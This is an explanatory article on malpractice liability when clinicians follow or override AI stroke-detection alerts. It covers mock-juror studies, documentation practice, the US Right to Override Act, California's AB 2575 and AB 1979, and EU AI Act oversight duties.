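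A radiologist who misses a clot on CTA has a better defence if it was a small M2 clot that competent readers often miss. The tool's failure to flag it adds little to that defence, because these tools miss many M2 clots that a careful reader would see.

Rejecting an alert that turns out to be correct isn't automatically negligent. A radiologist who traced the flagged artery, compared it with an earlier scan and asked the neurologist to re-examine the patient has probably done what a careful colleague would do. Dismissing the alert without opening the images, because the tool is often wrong, falls short of that standard.

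Even a patient who proves fault can lose on causation. English courts normally require proof that, with proper care, the patient would more likely than not have avoided the harm. An hour's delay lowers the share of patients who live independently by about 5.2 percentage points, so most patients who lose their independence after such a delay would probably have lost it anyway. Missing thrombectomy altogether does more harm, but the average benefit of the procedure can still be too small to meet this test. On the pooled M2 figures given earlier (58% independent with thrombectomy, 40% without), the procedure would have helped about 18 of every 60 patients who remained dependent without it, or 30%.

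A clinician can be clearly at fault and still not be liable, although experts can argue that a particular patient had better odds, and some US states compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery.

### When the hospital or manufacturer shares the blame

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. In the NHS, the trust is normally the defendant and pays any damages, whereas American patients often sue the physician by name. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys software that does not cover the basilar artery and never tells its staff, or if it has nobody on call to read scans at night.

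The manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. A label stating that the software cannot rule out an LVO helps the manufacturer's defense, because it tells users to check the scan themselves. The label would help much less if the manufacturer knew that the software had started missing M1 clots after an update and didn't warn users.

*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, written in 2020 about the UK and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable, which leaves liability with whoever made the final decision. EU law is becoming less favourable to developers. A revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients who claim under it must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have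 to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for the AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Several parties can be at fault for one injury. Suppose an update makes the tool miss more clots, the hospital ignores its own audit, and a radiologist reports the scan without checking M2. A court might assign 40% of the blame to the manufacturer and 30% each to the hospital and the radiologist. The manufacturer would rather argue that the radiologist's failure to override the tool was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the original fault and the injury. If the court agreed, the manufacturer would pay nothing.

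### What mock jurors decided

No published judgment appears to have settled a dispute over stroke-detection software, so the best evidence of how jurors might react comes from experiments. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a patient or family suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality. One case concerned a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

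AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the full results, with 652 participants for the bleed case and 682 for the chest cancer case. The investigators randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, which differed only in what they said about AI. Two versions gave an error rate, which was either the false discovery rate or the *false omission rate* (the share of the tool's negative results that are wrong). Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

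| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found the abnormality, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI did about 17 percentage points worse than one who had no AI. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist did 6 points better than one who had no AI, but chance could explain that difference.

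Telling participants the error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case and less in the cancer case. Defence lawyers will presumably want to use these rates, but both can mislead. Participants who heard the 1% rate may have reasoned that a bleed must be very hard to see if such a good tool missed it. Yet if 7% of head CTs show a bleed and the tool's specificity is 95%, a 1% false omission rate means it misses about one bleed in eight. The 50% rate could also work against the radiologist. A patient's lawyer could argue, although participants did not hear this, that an even chance of a bleed is an excellent reason to withhold a clot-dissolving drug.

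The same group then tested whether the way the radiologist read the scan affected whom people sided with. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old whose head CT the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist found no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and then suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) told that the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI.

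Both radiologists in that experiment made the same mistake with the same result, so participants seem to have given credit for visible care. A stroke specialist who scrolls through the unmarked CTA before turning on the AI's marks might get similar credit, but the experiment didn't test that. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird warns that the penalty for disagreeing with the AI gives radiologists a reason to go along with it, and that patients then undergo extra scans and tests.

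An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. Physicians who accepted advice to give standard care were judged more favorably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care offered no similar protection. Getting a flagged CTA read urgently is standard care, so a clinician who responds to an LVO alert that way should be fairly safe on either set of results.

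None of these experiments can predict a verdict. Participants read a short description on their own, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. In the two radiology experiments, participants judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, so they did not have to consider causation or the hospital's share of the blame. Most US malpractice cases settle out of court, as Penn State notes, although how lawyers expect jurors to decide probably affects the settlements. In England, a judge normally decides these claims without a jury.

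Every radiologist in the two radiology experiments had also missed something, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alert and put a patient through a needless procedure.

### Whether a written override helps or exposes the clinician

Leaving a rejected alert out of the notes rarely hides the disagreement, because the software logs its output and the time. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Some staff may prefer to write nothing because a note would prove they knew about the alert. But without a note, the patient's lawyer can show the court the bleed the AI marked, and the radiologist has to explain from memory, perhaps years later, why it looked harmless.

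A note made at the time also guards against hindsight, because it records what the clinician knew before anyone learned the outcome. The sample entry for the man with the narrowed artery would probably withstand scrutiny even if he had turned out to have a stroke, because it gives the evidence for dismissing the alert. An entry that read only "disagreed with AI" could be worse than no entry, because it would show that the radiologist knew of the alert but give no reason for dismissing it.

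The mock jurors learned about the radiologist's first reading from the case description. A real radiologist would need a timestamped entry, made before the AI's result appeared, to prove that reading.

Some entries expose the clinician to liability. Writing "50% chance of LVO" helps a physician who then acts on the estimate, but if the physician waits for the morning report, the note becomes the best evidence the patient's lawyer has. US hospitals commonly tell staff not to mention incident reports in a patient's notes, because a mention can help the patient's lawyers demand the report. A US hospital would probably want to remove the last sentence of the woman's sample entry, though staff should still file the report.

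These are inferences from how courts use evidence. No study appears to have compared claims in which the clinician documented the override with claims in which the clinician did not.

### The Right to Override Act

Malpractice law does not stop a hospital from punishing a clinician whose override harmed nobody. The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Senators Markey and Blumenthal, would prevent this. It would require hospitals that use AI to support clinical decisions to have a policy allowing professionals to override an output promptly when they judge this appropriate for the patient. It would also require these hospitals to train staff in the tool's limits and set up an AI committee with at least as many non-managers as managers.

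Under the bill, an employer could not retaliate against anyone for an override that complied with the policy. The bill defines retaliation broadly, to include worse shifts, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges, which matters to the many American physicians who treat patients in hospitals that do not employ them. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times as much for repeat violations. In the U.S. Senate draft, clinicians could also sue, with statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override.

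The bill also limits the use of *override data*, meaning any record of whether staff followed the AI's outputs. Employers could not share this data if it named a clinician or covered a group small enough for its members to be identified. At a hospital with one radiologist on duty at night, even a count of overnight overrides would identify that person. Hospitals could still review the tool's performance, so a local audit could go ahead if its reports left out names and shifts.

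These limits would not apply in malpractice cases, where a patient's lawyer could use the data to argue that a radiologist rejects far more alerts than colleagues do.

The Senate referred the bill to its health committee on 9 October 2025, the day it was introduced, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

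### California's two bills

California came closer to protecting overrides when both houses of its legislature passed Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575 in August 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), had two main provisions.

- Employers could not retaliate against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's override of an AI output, or reliance on it.
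- A developer or hospital whose AI had allegedly harmed a patient could not argue that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause.

Staff would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except for any procedure that required them to defer to the AI.

The second provision of AB 2575 would have stopped defendants from escaping liability by blaming the person who failed to catch the error. This would have extended a California rule that already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). The manufacturer in the earlier example could still have argued that its 40% share was too high, because the bill allowed evidence of other people's fault.

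Nurses' unions saw both provisions as protection against becoming scapegoats. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, argued that employers want machines to overrule nurses, who catch errors every day before they reach patients. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega described a "double bind" in which staff are blamed if they follow a wrong output but risk retaliation if they override it.

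A coalition of physician, hospital and industry groups opposed the bill. In an 18 August letter to senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), the coalition objected that staff could override AI without review or supervision, and that hospitals would risk liability if they addressed a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. It also objected to the paperwork required by the bill's disclosure rules, but legislators removed those rules before the final vote.

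The concern about review is reasonable, because clinicians who reject AI advice are often wrong, as they were in the study of ear images. California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes the final bill as forbidding adverse action "even when a patient is harmed", but that is true only if the override was the sole reason for the action. A hospital could still have disciplined a radiologist for dismissing an alert without opening the scan. It might have had to defend its reasons before the state's Labor Commissioner, though, and some hospitals might have let poor decisions pass to avoid that.

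Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. The bill's drafters had tried to prevent this. Under the final text, the Commissioner would not have had to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, and a finding of retaliation would not have settled a malpractice case. The objection still has some force, because in practice it is hard to tell whether a hospital punished an override or poor care without forming some view of the care. It does not apply to the provision on superseding causes, which the veto message did not discuss.

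Newsom signed a weaker bill, AB 1979, on the same day. It requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the bill. The law also bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed professionals, according to Nonalgorithmic. A hospital policy of cancelling stroke calls whenever the software raised no alert would be hard to reconcile with the duty to protect independent judgment. However, AB 1979 lacks the protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have provided.

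Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for, and that both vetoed bills would have protected health care workers.

Older laws may help staff who bypass a senior colleague. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report dangers to health or safety, and California protects hospital staff who complain about unsafe care. Legislators wrote both laws for people who raise concerns, and the laws less clearly cover a junior doctor who just phones the thrombectomy centre about one patient.

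### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU AI Act imposes duties on manufacturers and hospitals rather than giving clinicians a right to override. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. An LVO alert that opens the full CTA makes this oversight easier.

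Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An emergency physician who does not read CTAs would probably not qualify as the only person overseeing an LVO tool.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. The log-keeping duty described earlier is also in Article 26, so the same dates apply.

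The duties could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the European Commission has proposed revising the medical device rules and making them the main framework for these products.

### Responsibility without time or authority

Laws that preserve human judgment also make it easier to blame the clinician. As Bihorac argues in Nonalgorithmic, naming the clinician as the decision-maker does not settle what happens when they have to resist a system the hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

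The objection is strongest for someone like the woman's physician, who receives the software's result and decides whether to call for help but cannot read the CTA. If the hospital has no reader on call, making this physician the final decision-maker does little except assign legal blame. Radiologists can have the authority to make the decision but lack the time to review the scans. In the experiment described earlier, NHS readers using AI took about three minutes per head CT, so 20 more alerts would add about an hour of work to a radiologist's already full night shift.

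Hospital groups reply that clinicians are already in charge. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) states that clinicians "hold full authority over care decisions". When an early version of AB 1979 would have required hospitals to *ensure* independent judgment, the association objected to an "accountability mismatch", because the duty fell on the hospital and not on the clinician. The objection is partly right, since no employer can make a radiologist think independently. But the hospital does control the rota, the reading queue, the alert settings and whether a physician can reach a specialist overnight, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for those.

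The law should not relieve clinicians of all responsibility, because that would also protect a radiologist who never opened the scan. It can instead protect the act of disagreeing and leave the quality of the decision open to review, which is roughly what the final version of AB 2575 attempted. That protection would not have given the woman's physician anyone to read the CTA. Of the laws described here, Article 26 comes closest to requiring hospitals to provide someone, but it would apply to her hospital's software only if the hospital is in the EU, and not before August 2028.
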